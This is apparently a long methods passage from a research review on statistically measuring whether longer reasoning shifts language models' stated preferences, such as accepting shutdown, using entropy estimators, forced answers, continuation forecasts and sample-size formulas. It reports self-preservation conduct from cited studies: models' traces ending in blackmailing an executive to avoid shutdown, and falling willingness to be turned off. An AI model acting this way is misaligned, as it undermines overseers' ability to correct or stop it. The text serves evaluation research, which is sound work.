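For five equally likely options, that is 0.2 nats with 10 runs and 0.02 with 100. (The formula is approximate, and the exact figure for 10 runs is 0.23.)

The bias creates false trends when the number of runs differs between budgets. Long traces take more compute, so a researcher might sample 100 at the low budget and only 10 at the high one. If the model chooses evenly among five options at both budgets, the estimates will average 1.59 and 1.38 nats. Longer reasoning will appear to make the model more consistent, although the distribution of its choices is the same. Discarding unfinished high-budget answers has a similar effect because it leaves fewer runs to count.

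Using equal numbers of runs removes the false trend but can still shrink a real one, because the bias grows with the number of options in use. Suppose the model uses two options equally at the low budget and five equally at the high budget, so that the true entropy rises by 0.92 nats. With 10 runs at each budget, the measured rise will average 0.74. The same bias makes the reported rise too small in experiments that find entropy rising when researchers force traces to continue.

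Nested designs are especially prone to this bias. The total entropy is estimated from all the answers together, perhaps 500, and has almost no bias, but the entropy within each trace may be estimated from only five. If both options are equally likely after every trace, the true within-trace entropy is 0.69 nats, but five answers per trace give an average estimate of 0.58. The missing 0.12 nats is then counted as information from the trace, which looks like evidence that the traces decide the answer. The corrected variance formulas above avoid this problem for two-option questions, which is a good reason to prefer them.

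### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction adds the expected shortfall back. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) credits Miller with the first version. The form now called Miller-Madow adds (K̂ − 1)/(2*n*), where K̂ is the number of different answers observed and *n* is the number of samples. For five samples, Zhao calculates a correction of 0.1 nats if two different answers appear and 0.4 nats if all five differ.

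Zhao also shows a useful way to report it. Zhao's main finding was that solutions were more often correct if their entropy never rose from one step to the next. Small-sample bias could have created or hidden such rises, but the smallest rise in the data was 0.12 nats, and the correction changes by only 0.1 when the number of observed answers changes by one. Zhao concludes that applying the correction would not have reclassified any solution.

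The Miller-Madow correction counts only the answers that appear in the sample. If all the runs agree, it adds nothing, even when other answers are possible. With 50 equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.91 nats, but 10 runs can give at most 2.30, and the correction raises that to 2.75 at best. Free-text questions can easily have more possible answers than there are runs.

Other estimators try to allow for the unseen answers. One method, which Chao and Shen developed to measure the diversity of species, uses the number of answers that appear exactly once. If four of ten runs each gave an answer that no other run gave, it estimates that unseen answers have a combined probability of about 40% and adjusts the entropy upward. McCabe and colleagues modified this method and tested it on five language models. On a set of biomedical questions, with 100 samples as the reference, their version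 reduced the mean squared error of a 10-sample estimate from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The typical error was still more than 0.8 nats.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared eight entropy estimators on 72 simulated distributions with 10 runs each. The best choice depended on whether there were more options than runs. The James-Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares toward an equal split, did well with 10 or fewer options. When those options were equally likely, its typical error was 0.26 nats, compared with 0.33 for the uncorrected estimate. With 20 to 50 options, its error rose to 1.35, hardly better than the uncorrected 1.39, while McCabe and Huang's own method had an error of 0.49. They note that no estimator is unbiased in general, and that those with the least bias tend to vary more from sample to sample. Entropy is easier to estimate for a preference question with a short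 list of options, and extra runs quickly make the choice of estimator unimportant.

Bayesian estimators start from an assumption about the shares and update it with the data. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Dirichlet prior, which acts as though each of the *K* options had already appeared α times. If option *j* then appears cⱼ times in *n* runs, the expected entropy is

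E[H] = ψ(1 + *K*α + *n*) − Σ [(α + cⱼ)/(*K*α + *n*)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that behaves much like a logarithm. The method gives a sensible answer even when all the runs agree, since a few unanimous runs don't prove that the model never answers otherwise.

The size of that answer depends on the prior, even when the data are the same. If all 10 runs accept, the estimate is 0.25 nats with two options and α = 1, and 0.84 nats with five options and the same α. Lowering α to 0.1 with five options reduces it to 0.14 nats.

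Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to learn how many possible meanings to expect, and they also use the probability of each generated text. Their estimator needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to detect false answers equally well. But detection only requires ranking answers by how likely they are to be false, which is easier than measuring entropy accurately. McCabe and Huang found that five quite different estimators performed almost identically on this ranking task. To use Ciosek and colleagues' estimator, a preference study would need training questions that resemble its own and would have to assume that the same prior on the number of meanings suits both budgets.

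A Bayesian estimate can create a false trend opposite to that of the uncorrected estimate. With five options and α = 1, 100 unanimous low-budget runs give 0.20 nats and 10 unanimous high-budget runs give 0.84, so longer reasoning appears to make a perfectly consistent model less certain. Sampling the same number of runs at each budget prevents both false trends. If the data already exist, the researcher can repeatedly draw 10 of the 100 low-budget runs at random and compare the average entropy of those subsets with the high-budget figure.

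## Is the answer drifting or wandering within a trace?

Votes and entropy describe only where traces end. Telling a steady drift from a random walk requires readings at several points along each trace.

### Taking readings along a trace

The basic method is to cut each trace at fixed points, force an answer at every cut, and compare each trace's answers across cuts. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used an efficient version on multiple-choice exam questions in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, closed the thinking section, and had the model generate a single token. They then read the probability of each answer letter at that token, so one short call gave them the probability of every option instead of one sampled answer.

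For a question with two options, the researcher can turn *p*, the probability of "accept", into log-odds:

L = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.66 at 84% and −1.66 at 16%. They have no upper or lower limit, so they are a convenient scale for a leaning that moves in steps.

The experiments measured correctness, but one problem they revealed could easily affect preference questions too. In 27% of its traces, the model Qwen3-8B wrote a formatting command that puts a box around the answer. The command made the model more likely to answer "A", and its accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the end of the trace. If "accept" were option A on a shutdown question, this bias would look like a late drift toward accepting. Running every item with the letters swapped would reveal the bias.

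Ballon and colleagues also replaced the traces with other text of the same length. Compared with answering with no trace, accuracy rose by 18 to 33 percentage points with the model's own full trace. It changed by −4 to +4 points with random tokens and by −18 to +3 with a trace from a different question. Shuffling the tokens of the original trace left a gain of 0 to 11 points. The same replacements would work for preferences. If forced acceptance falls as much after random tokens as after real reasoning, length explains the fall better than the content of the reasoning does.

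### How drift and random steps build up

Suppose a researcher reads the log-odds of accepting shutdown every 500 tokens. In trace *i*, the change over interval *j* can be written as

change = μ + dᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The common drift, μ, is the same in every trace. The trace-specific drift, dᵢ, lasts for the whole of one trace but differs between traces, and it averages zero across them. The random step, eᵢⱼ, is new in every interval and also averages zero. If the trace-specific drifts have variance D and the random steps have variance S, then after *n* intervals

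mean change = *n*μ,

variance of the change = *n*²D + *n*S.

If all traces drift in the same direction at the same rate, the mean shifts in proportion to length and the variance stays the same. If each trace takes random steps, the variance grows in proportion to length, as in the earlier coin-toss walk. If each trace has its own steady drift, the variance grows with the square of the length, because the steps within a trace add up instead of partly cancelling. This could happen if some traces start by describing the user's unfinished work and keep returning to it, while others start by describing the model as a tool and build on that.

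Drift therefore overtakes random steps if a trace is long enough. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for probabilities. Suppose each step is expected to move the probability by at least 3 points, always in the same direction, and the unpredictable part of a step never exceeds 5 points. After 25 steps the expected move is at least 75 points, and their bound guarantees a move of at least 14 points in 95% of traces. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst case. It also can't apply indefinitely, since a probability can move by at most 100 points.

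### The variance-ratio test

Economists use the variance-ratio test to check whether share prices follow a random walk. For traces, the ratio is the variance of the total change from the first reading to the last, divided by the sum of the variances of the changes over each interval. If the changes over different intervals are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total change, so the ratio is 1.

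Each invented case in the table below has four intervals, and the change over each interval has a variance of 0.25, so the denominator is always 1.00.

| What happens within traces | Mean change | Variance of the whole change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Random steps and a common drift of −0.2 per interval | −0.8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Trace-specific drifts only | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
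| Random steps (S = 0.20) and trace-specific drifts (D = 0.05) | 0 | 1.60 | 1.6 |
| Steady leaning, with fresh noise in every reading | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The common drift does not affect the ratio, because each variance measures spread around the mean. The mean change tests for a directed shift, and the ratio shows how the traces spread around it. In the last row the leaning never moves, so each change is only the difference between two noisy readings, and these differences vary no more after four intervals than after one.

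With 100 traces and normally distributed random steps, sampling error gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a ratio of 1.6 would be clear evidence against a pure random walk. A researcher who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can shuffle each interval's changes among the traces, recalculate the ratio, and repeat many times. Shuffling keeps each interval's mean and variance but breaks any link between intervals.

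A ratio of 1 is weaker evidence, because trace-specific drifts raise the ratio and noisy readings lower it, so the two effects can cancel. If D is 0.05, each reading has a noise variance of 0.10, and there are no random steps, the change over one interval has variance 0.25 and the whole change has variance 1.00, so the ratio is exactly 1. Over two intervals the ratio is 0.8, whereas a real random walk gives 1 at every length, so the ratio should be calculated over several lengths.

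Noise in a reading includes anything that affects one cut but not the next, such as an emphatic sentence just before the cut. Averaging readings from a few neighbouring cuts reduces this noise.

### Bounded scales and unequal lengths

Traces can drift in probability even when they have no drift in log-odds. Suppose every trace starts at 84% and its log-odds take random steps that average zero, until the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across traces. The average log-odds stay at 1.66, but the average probability falls to about 74%, because a trace at 84% has more room to fall than to rise. The same pull toward 50% made noise look like a changed preference in the yes-or-no examples. Zhou and colleagues work with probabilities throughout and note that drift in log-odds has to be calculated separately. Researchers who claim drift need to say which scale they mean, preferably before anyone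 sees the data.

Log-odds, by contrast, magnify small changes in probability near 0% and 100%. Going from 99% to 99.99% changes them about as much as going from 50% to 99%, so a few very confident traces can account for most of the variance. Capping the probabilities at 1% and 99% limits this effect, and repeating the analysis with a different cap shows whether the result depends on it.

Cutting at tenths of each trace, as Ballon and colleagues did, gives every trace a reading at every cut, but a tenth of a long trace contains more reasoning than a tenth of a short one. Suppose every trace drifts by −0.1 per 100 tokens, and half the traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000. The drift per tenth is then −0.1 in short traces and −0.3 in long ones. If random steps add an average variance of 0.05 per tenth, the variance ratio over the whole trace is 2.5. The traces then appear to have their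 own lasting drifts, although the drift per token is the same in all of them.

Cutting at fixed token counts avoids that problem, but some traces finish before the later cuts, and averaging only the traces still running brings back the selection effect described earlier. Holding each finished trace at its final answer keeps every trace in the calculation. This leaves the expected ratio at 1 if the steps average zero, but if there is a common drift, finished traces stop drifting while the others continue, which again raises the ratio above 1. A high ratio is therefore easiest to interpret when traces have similar lengths or the mean hardly moves.

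### Why a forecast cannot drift

A researcher could let the partial trace continue many times, rather than forcing an answer, and record how often it ends in each answer. The resulting probability, called the continuation forecast, behaves very differently from a forced answer.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, as long as the way of continuing stays fixed, the forecast has no expected drift. If F(*t*) is the forecast after *t* steps, then

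E[F(*t* + 1) | the trace so far] = F(*t*).

The forecast at any point in a trace is the share of continuations from there that end in "accept", so it already includes the average effect of the reasoning still to come. Suppose the forecast is 70%, and half of the continuations begin with a paragraph that raises it to 90%. After the other half's first paragraph, the forecast must average 50%, because the forecasts after the next paragraph have to average 70% overall. If they averaged 80%, then 80% of all the continuations would end in "accept", and the forecast before the paragraph would already have been 80%.

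The theorem is about the probability of a correct final answer, but its proof works for any outcome that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the model chooses option A. It also works for any quantity with fixed limits, such as the expected final rating on a seven-point scale.

The forced answer has no such protection and can drift. If a(*t*) is the probability that a forced answer at step *t* is "accept", and forced and final answers agree once the trace has ended, then

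F(*t*) − a(*t*) = the total drift in the forced answer still to be expected.

Two partial traces could each have a 50% chance of ending in acceptance, even though forcing an answer now would produce acceptance 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Continuing to reason should then lower acceptance by 25 points in the first and raise it by 25 points in the second. A flat forecast of the final answer therefore does not show that reasoning leaves the model's leaning unchanged. Detecting a change requires comparing the forecast with the forced answer at the same point.

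If the probability of acceptance under a forced answer did not drift, the average share of acceptances would be the same wherever the traces were stopped. So if forced acceptance falls from 84% at an early cut to 69% at the end of the same traces, and the sample is large enough, the probability must be drifting. That drift doesn't have to come from a directed shift in the latent leaning, because a random walk in log-odds can also lower the average probability.

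The way of continuing has to stay fixed, because a forecast made under one set of rules is a poor guide to traces run under another. Zhou and colleagues sampled continuations from 12 points where a maths trace held a correct answer but later ended wrong. They first gave the continuations 4,096 more tokens and never forced a final answer. Only 16% ended correctly, largely because 76% ran out of tokens before answering. When the continuations had the same remaining budget and scoring rules as the original traces, 48% ended correctly.

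The theorem also provides a check on the resampling. At every cut, the average forecast over all traces should match the final share from the original runs, apart from sampling error. If the average rises or falls steadily across cuts, something changed between them, such as the token limit.

### Forecasts must spread out

Although the average forecast stays the same, individual forecasts must diverge. Before the model writes anything, every trace for an item has the same forecast because they share a prompt. When the traces finish, every forecast is 0 or 1. If 84% of runs accept, the variance of the forecasts across traces grows from zero to 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13, whether arguments or chance determine the answers.

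Forecasts can spread toward 0 and 1 quickly. Another result from Zhou and colleagues limits how much uncertainty, measured as F(1 − F), can remain when each step removes at least a fixed fraction of it. If that fraction is 10%, the average of F(1 − F) is at most about 0.03 after 20 steps, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Any model that eventually answers would produce a plot of forecasts fanning out toward 0 and 1, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the model is becoming erratic.

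Estimated forecasts also spread because chance adds to their variance. With four continuations per cut, the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The correction given earlier for several answers per trace removes this added variance.

### Continuing from the same point

Zhou and colleagues compared forced answers with forecasts on maths problems. In each trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they looked for the first checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens at which the forced answer was correct. This gave 379 checkpoints, chosen without regard to how the traces ended. They sampled four new continuations from each.

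Every forced answer was correct, so any wrong continuation counted as a loss. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. The loss was uneven, since all four continuations ended in the correct answer at 348 of the points, and two or more ended in a wrong answer at only 13.

The losses also tended to recur on the same problems. In a separate run with eight new traces for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. If every problem had the same risk, we would expect none to have five or more such traces out of eight, but five problems did. Ten problems produced 40% of the cases. A small average drift can thus come from large drifts on a few items, so it makes sense to test preference items separately before pooling them.

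Because the experiment started only from correct answers, it could detect losses in accuracy but not gains. As described earlier, traces that were still running gained accuracy overall. A preference study needs to start from both accepting and declining answers. Suppose forced answers accept in 84 of 100 partial traces, and 69 of the traces end in acceptance. Perhaps 22% of the traces on each side switched, which looks like noise, or perhaps 18% of the accepting traces switched and none of the declining ones did, which looks like a directed shift. Continuing from the 16 declining points would help to show which happened, because about 22% of those continuations would accept in the noisy case and almost none in the directed case.

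The number of switches counted depends on how often the researcher checks the answer. In 240 maths traces, Zhou and colleagues found five that went from an early correct answer to a wrong final one when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256. More frequent checks can catch brief correct answers that wider spacing misses, so counts of changed answers are comparable between budgets only if the spacing is the same.

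In their planted-error experiment, described earlier, forced answers repeated the planted wrong answer 64.4% of the time, but only 5.0% of continued traces ended on it. Accuracy was about 61 points higher after continuing, so the accuracy of forced answers could be expected to rise by about that much over the rest of the trace. A researcher who cut the traces just after the planted error would record a large swing followed by a reversal, which would lower the variance ratio.

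The model may recover partly because it didn't write the planted sentence itself. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a trace usually have less effect than the model's own sentences with a similar meaning. Consistent with this, when 12 maths traces ended wrong without any planted sentence, new continuations from the same points kept the right answer only about half the time. All of these continuation results come from maths, so they may not apply to stated preferences.

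### The Martingale Score

Statisticians call a process with no expected drift a martingale. The beliefs of someone who updates them by the rules of probability should have this property too, because a person who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether the beliefs that language models express behave this way. They fit the line

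Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b,

where b is the belief before a reasoning step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δb is the change that follows. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further, or fall less, than low ones. The name for this pattern in the paper is belief entrenchment.

The researchers used three kinds of question: forecasts of future events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They tested six models with three different system prompts. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself.

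When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinion questions, which are the closest to preferences. With a slope of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step than one that starts at 0.2. Debate results were less consistent, and none of the 18 debate slopes on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

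Other results make the score harder to interpret. Telling the models to hold on to their initial beliefs should have raised the score, but the average was 0.082 with that instruction, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 with an instruction to think critically. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. When models reasoned by themselves, the only three negative slopes came from paper decisions made under the instruction to hold on to initial beliefs, which is the opposite of what that instruction should produce.

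A positive slope shows that beliefs are predictably moving apart, which can happen without an overall shift toward one option. If reasoning raised every belief by 0.1, the slope would be zero, even though every update would be predictable and in the same direction. The average change measures a directed shift, so a preference study should report it alongside the slope.

A positive slope also does not prove that a model is biased toward its initial judgment. Writers often begin with a hedged statement and end with a firm one, and a model trained on their work may do the same. He et al. found some evidence against this harmless explanation, because predictions were less accurate in the forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero. They did not find the same link for paper decisions, and the opinion questions have no right answers to check against.

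The belief values came from another language model, GPT-4o, which rated each reasoning step numerically. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated fewer than 200 beliefs, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models. This agreement can't rule out a bias that the raters share, such as reading confident wording as stronger belief.

Random errors in the judge's numbers have the opposite effect. If a starting reading is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, which lowers the slope. When such errors make up 20% of the variance in the starting readings, a model with no entrenchment will have an expected slope of −0.2. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the positive slopes, but a model with a slope of zero could still be entrenched.

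The same regression works within one preference item, with log-odds from forced answers in place of the judge's numbers. A positive slope across 100 traces would mean that traces above and below the average move further apart, as they do when each has its own lasting drift. Taking two separate readings at the starting point, one to predict the change and one to calculate it, removes the spurious negative slope caused by measurement error if the two readings' errors are unrelated.

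### Finding the sentences that move the answer

Reading the answer at a few cuts in a trace shows roughly when it moves. Macar and colleagues developed a finer method that tests individual sentences. In their scenario about shutdown and blackmail, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence, they regenerated the trace 100 times from just before that sentence. They compared outcomes after the original sentence with outcomes after replacements that had a different meaning.

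Replacing a sentence once can understate its importance, because the model may make the same point again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until nothing similar remained anywhere in the trace. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models.

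Removing the model's statements about its own survival changed the outcomes only slightly. Macar and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and got values of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive about his affair, had a larger effect. In these traces, the decision therefore seems to have depended more on the model finding and planning a way to apply pressure than on what it wrote about its own survival. The researchers call this result only suggestive because it is based on text alone.

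KL divergence has no direction. For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers used a signed measure instead:

effect of a sentence = P(yes | trace up to and including it) − P(yes | trace just before it).

A sentence's effect is the change in the continuation forecast when the model writes it. By the forecast theorem, these effects average to zero over all the sentences the model might have written at that point. Some kinds of sentence can still reliably raise or lower the forecast, and those are the ones to look for.

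Macar and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to interview job applicants. They varied only the applicant's name on each résumé, generated 500 traces per version and grouped similar sentences together. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified were among those that pushed the decision toward "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a "no" decision 99% of the time, so counting which sentences accompany an answer would have ranked it near the top. But it had a tiny effect, because the model had already decided by then.

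The groups of sentences that pushed toward "yes" or "no" also appeared at somewhat different rates for different names. The correlation between a group's effect and its difference in frequency was 0.25 when comparing names typical of Black women with names typical of White men. In a separate analysis, the sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

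The same approach could locate the source of a shift between reasoning budgets. Suppose traces mention the user's unfinished work in 20% of low-budget runs and 70% of high-budget runs, and resampling shows that mentioning it lowers the chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points. The extra mentions would then lower acceptance by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, enough to explain a fall from 84% to 69%.

Another option is to copy text from one condition into the other, as the researchers did when they pasted hinted traces into prompts without the hint. To test budgets, one could paste growing portions of high-budget traces into the low-budget prompt and let the model continue. If pasting just the first few sentences lowers acceptance, the higher budget has changed how traces begin. If acceptance falls only when the pasted text extends past the point where low-budget traces usually stop, the extra reasoning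 is a better explanation.

Such a test should use all the high-budget traces, not just those that declined. The hint experiment used traces that had ended in the hinted answer. Any trace chosen for its ending will lead to that ending more often as the pasted portion grows, so some of the gradual rise would have appeared without a hint. In the same experiment, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, which is a more direct sign that hints change the reasoning.

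### Drift in hidden states

A model's hidden states are the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, describe how these numbers move from one sentence to the next with a drift-and-diffusion equation:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW.

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the drift, and B sets the size of the random steps dW. Z is the regime, a phase of reasoning with its own drift and noise. The model switches between regimes at random.

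Carson and Reisizadeh's equation depends on strong assumptions. They reduce the hidden states from thousands of dimensions to 40, which keep about half of the variance, discard the smallest movements, and assume that the noise within each regime follows a bell curve. They fitted four regimes to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight older models. The full version explained about 70% of the variance in the next hidden state (the paper gives both 0.68 and 0.74), compared with 35% for a version in which the drift didn't depend on the current state. Hidden states therefore don't follow a pure random walk, but their drift may reflect a change of topic or the layout of an argument and have nothing to do with the answer.

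One of their experiments does connect hidden states to a stated position. They fed misinformation to two models during roughly 50 sentences of reasoning and asked at each step whether a false claim was true. Most traces either kept rejecting the claim or switched sharply to accepting it, and the fitted equation predicted the final position 88% of the time for one model and 85% for the other. The prompts deliberately pushed in one direction, so this is evidence that the equation can describe an imposed shift. Applying the equation to a preference that moves without such a push would also require measuring the preference at every step, and the forced answer already provides that measurement without any model of the hidden states.

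## How many traces are needed?

The number of traces needed depends on the size of the change a researcher wants to detect and on whether the claim covers one item or preferences more generally. A single item can require anywhere from a few dozen to more than a thousand traces per budget. For a claim about a whole class of questions, extra traces soon stop helping, and the researcher has to write more items instead.

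### One item with two answers

Sample-size formulas rest on two conventions. A 5% two-sided error rate means that if the reasoning budget makes no difference, the test will still report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the true difference is as large as the researcher assumed, the test will find it 80% of the time. If a model accepts shutdown with probability p₁ at the low budget and p₂ at the high one, the number of traces at each budget is

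*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power.

| True shares at the two budgets | Traces per budget |
|---|---|
| 50% against 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% against 60% | 385 |
| 60% against 47% | 227 |
| 84% against 69% | about 120 |
| 50% against 70% | 90 |

*Statistical primer* gives a common variant that pools the two shares in one part of the formula. Its numbers are slightly larger, at 1,565 for a change from 50% to 55%, 388 for 50% to 60%, and 93 for 50% to 70%. The fall from 60% to 47% was reported for Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off, and the requirement would be 227 if it came from a single item.

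As with majority votes, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of traces needed to detect it. Thirty traces per budget can reliably detect only a shift of about 32 points or more from an even split, such as 50% to 82%. If the true shift is 15 points, the test will miss it nearly four times in five. When the test does detect it, the estimate will be too large, because only observed differences of about 25 points or more reach significance. If the only published results from small studies are the significant ones, together they would therefore exaggerate the effect of reasoning.

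Rules of thumb for the number of traces don't transfer from other tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question and found diminishing returns beyond about 20, but it studied how reliably repeated trials settle the verdicts of models acting as judges. Twenty traces may be plenty for that and still far too few to detect a preference shift between budgets.

### Answers on a scale

Ratings allow separate tests for the centre and the spread. If the answers are roughly normal and *d* is the shift in the mean divided by the SD, the number of traces per budget is

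*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

For a change in spread, let *r* be the ratio of the new SD to the old one. Then

*n* ≈ 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)².

| Change between budgets | Traces per budget |
|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.25 SD | about 250 |
| Mean moves by 0.5 SD | 63 |
| SD rises by 25% | about 160 |
| SD rises by 50% | 49 |

The formula for means is an approximation. For a shift of half an SD, it gives 63, while the exact calculation gives 64, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

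A study can easily have enough traces to detect a shift but too few to detect a change in spread. With 63 traces per budget, it has an 80% chance of detecting a half-SD shift but only about a 42% chance of detecting a 25% rise in SD. Finding a shift and no significant change in spread therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning shifted the answers without making them more variable.

Added variance also makes shifts harder to detect. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a version of the formula for means that adds the two variances instead of doubling one. If the SD rises from 1.0 to 1.8, as in the dispersion example at the start, detecting a half-point shift takes about 133 traces per budget instead of 63.

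The figures for spread assume normally distributed answers, and real answers often require more traces. The SD depends on squared distances from the mean, so in a distribution with heavy tails (more extreme answers than a normal distribution), a few unusual traces largely determine the SD. In large samples, the required number of traces is multiplied by (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution. With a kurtosis of 6, detecting a 25% rise in the SD takes about 395 traces per budget, and detecting a 50% rise takes about 120.

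Short scales cause a different problem because answers pile up at the ends. Suppose a model's leaning centres on 6 on the seven-point shutdown scale, and anything above 7 is recorded as 7. If the noise in the leaning grows by 50%, from 1.0 to 1.5, the SD of the recorded answers grows by only 33%, from 0.92 to 1.22. Detecting that smaller increase takes about 90 traces per budget instead of 49. The recorded mean also falls from 5.9 to 5.8, although the centre of the leaning hasn't moved. Items whose answers start near the middle of the scale avoid most of this distortion.

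The choice of test also matters, because the textbook tests for unequal variances, the F test and Bartlett's test, raise too many false alarms when the data aren't normal. *A Comparative Study of Tests for Homogeneity of Variances* compared them with five others in simulations and found them much more sensitive to non-normal data and outliers. Power was below 50% in many of the non-normal scenarios with 20 or 50 observations per group, but above 80% in most of them with 200.

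Levene's test is a better default. It replaces each answer with its distance from the centre of its own group, then compares the average distances. The centre can be the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers before averaging. In the simulations in *Statistical tests for homogeneity of variance for clinical trials and recommendations*, the mean worked best for heavy-tailed data, though the trimmed mean is safer if the test's assumptions are in doubt. The trimmed mean also did well for skewed data. The Fligner-Killeen test, which ranks the distances instead of averaging them, is another robust option. The researcher should pick one of these options before seeing the data, since trying them all and reporting the most striking result would increase false alarms again.

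### Design before sample size

These calculations help only if the explanations predict different results on the item. In the earlier shutdown example, doubled noise and a shifted leaning predicted the same result on the first item, but on the mirror item doubled noise predicted 31% acceptance and a shifted leaning predicted 7%.

About 22 high-budget traces are enough to tell a 31% acceptance rate from a 7% one. Two or fewer of the 22 will end in acceptance about 82% of the time if the leaning has shifted, but only about 2% of the time if the noise has doubled.

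The figure of 22 is calculated as if both predictions were exact, but they come from estimated shares. Showing directly that the mirror item moved from its starting point of 16% takes about 120 traces per budget for a rise to 31%, or about 180 for a fall to 7%. Choosing the right item still matters more than sampling more traces.

### More traces or more items?

A precise result for one item is weak evidence about another. Most researchers want to know whether longer reasoning shifts a model's preferences about shutdown in general, and their items are only a sample of the questions they could have asked.

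Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluations in this way, as random samples from a much larger pool of questions. The paper concerns comparisons between two models' scores, mostly for correctness, but the mathematics applies to one model at two budgets. Suppose there are *N* items with *K* traces each at each budget. The smallest average shift that the study can detect with 80% power is

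δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*) / *N*].

Longer reasoning may move some items more than others, and ω is the SD of the true shifts across items. The σ² terms are the average variances between traces of the same item at the low and high budgets. Each is about 0.25 for yes-or-no items near an even split.

Sampling more traces shrinks only the σ² terms, so averaging out ω² requires more items. The table assumes that the true shift varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points.

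| Items | Traces per item at each budget | Total calls | Smallest detectable average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.7 points |
| 50 | 30 | 3,000 | 7.8 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 15 | 3,000 | 6.6 points |
| 300 | 5 | 3,000 | 5.7 points |

With 50 items, going from 30 traces to infinitely many lowers the threshold by less than two points. Spreading the same 3,000 calls over 300 items, with only five traces each, lowers it slightly more.

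The formula applies when the claim extends beyond the items in the study. If the researcher cares only about those 50 items, perhaps because a regulator has fixed the list, ω² drops out. Thirty traces per budget are then enough to detect an average shift of 5.1 points, and adding traces can make the detectable shift arbitrarily small. Both claims are legitimate, but they need different error bars, so researchers should state which one they are making.

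Miller recommends repeated sampling but does not measure how much it helps on real evaluations. Wang (2025) does, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, across a very large number of model comparisons. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from sampling different answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two models trained from the same starting point on a set of coding tasks, it was about six times as large, so repeated sampling helps a lot in such cases.

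All of Wang's data concern correctness, so a preference study needs a pilot to estimate ω. The SD of the items' measured shifts tends to overestimate ω because it also includes the randomness of the traces. With 30 traces per budget, true shifts with an SD of 15 points would appear to have an SD of about 20. Subtracting σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K* from the observed variance corrects for this.

The trace variance should be estimated from differences between traces within each item. Some researchers instead run the whole questionnaire several times and take the variance of the overall averages. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but Wang found that for 100 coin-toss questions run five times, the estimate from the overall averages was about 500 times as variable as the within-item estimate.

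Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce trace noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can turn trace noise into differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature from one to zero triples the variance between questions.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

If new items cost nothing to write, the best design for the average shift uses as many items as possible with one trace each at each budget. Good preference items do cost something, since someone has to write them, check the wording and confirm that the model understands them. If an extra item costs as much as *c* traces, and σ is about the same at both budgets, the best number of traces per item at each budget is

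*K* = (σ/ω) × √*c*.

With σ = 0.5 and ω = 0.15, this gives about 15 traces if an item costs as much as 20 calls. Thirty traces are best only if an item costs as much as about 80 calls. The formula balances cost against the average shift alone, so reporting on individual items still requires the numbers in the earlier tables.

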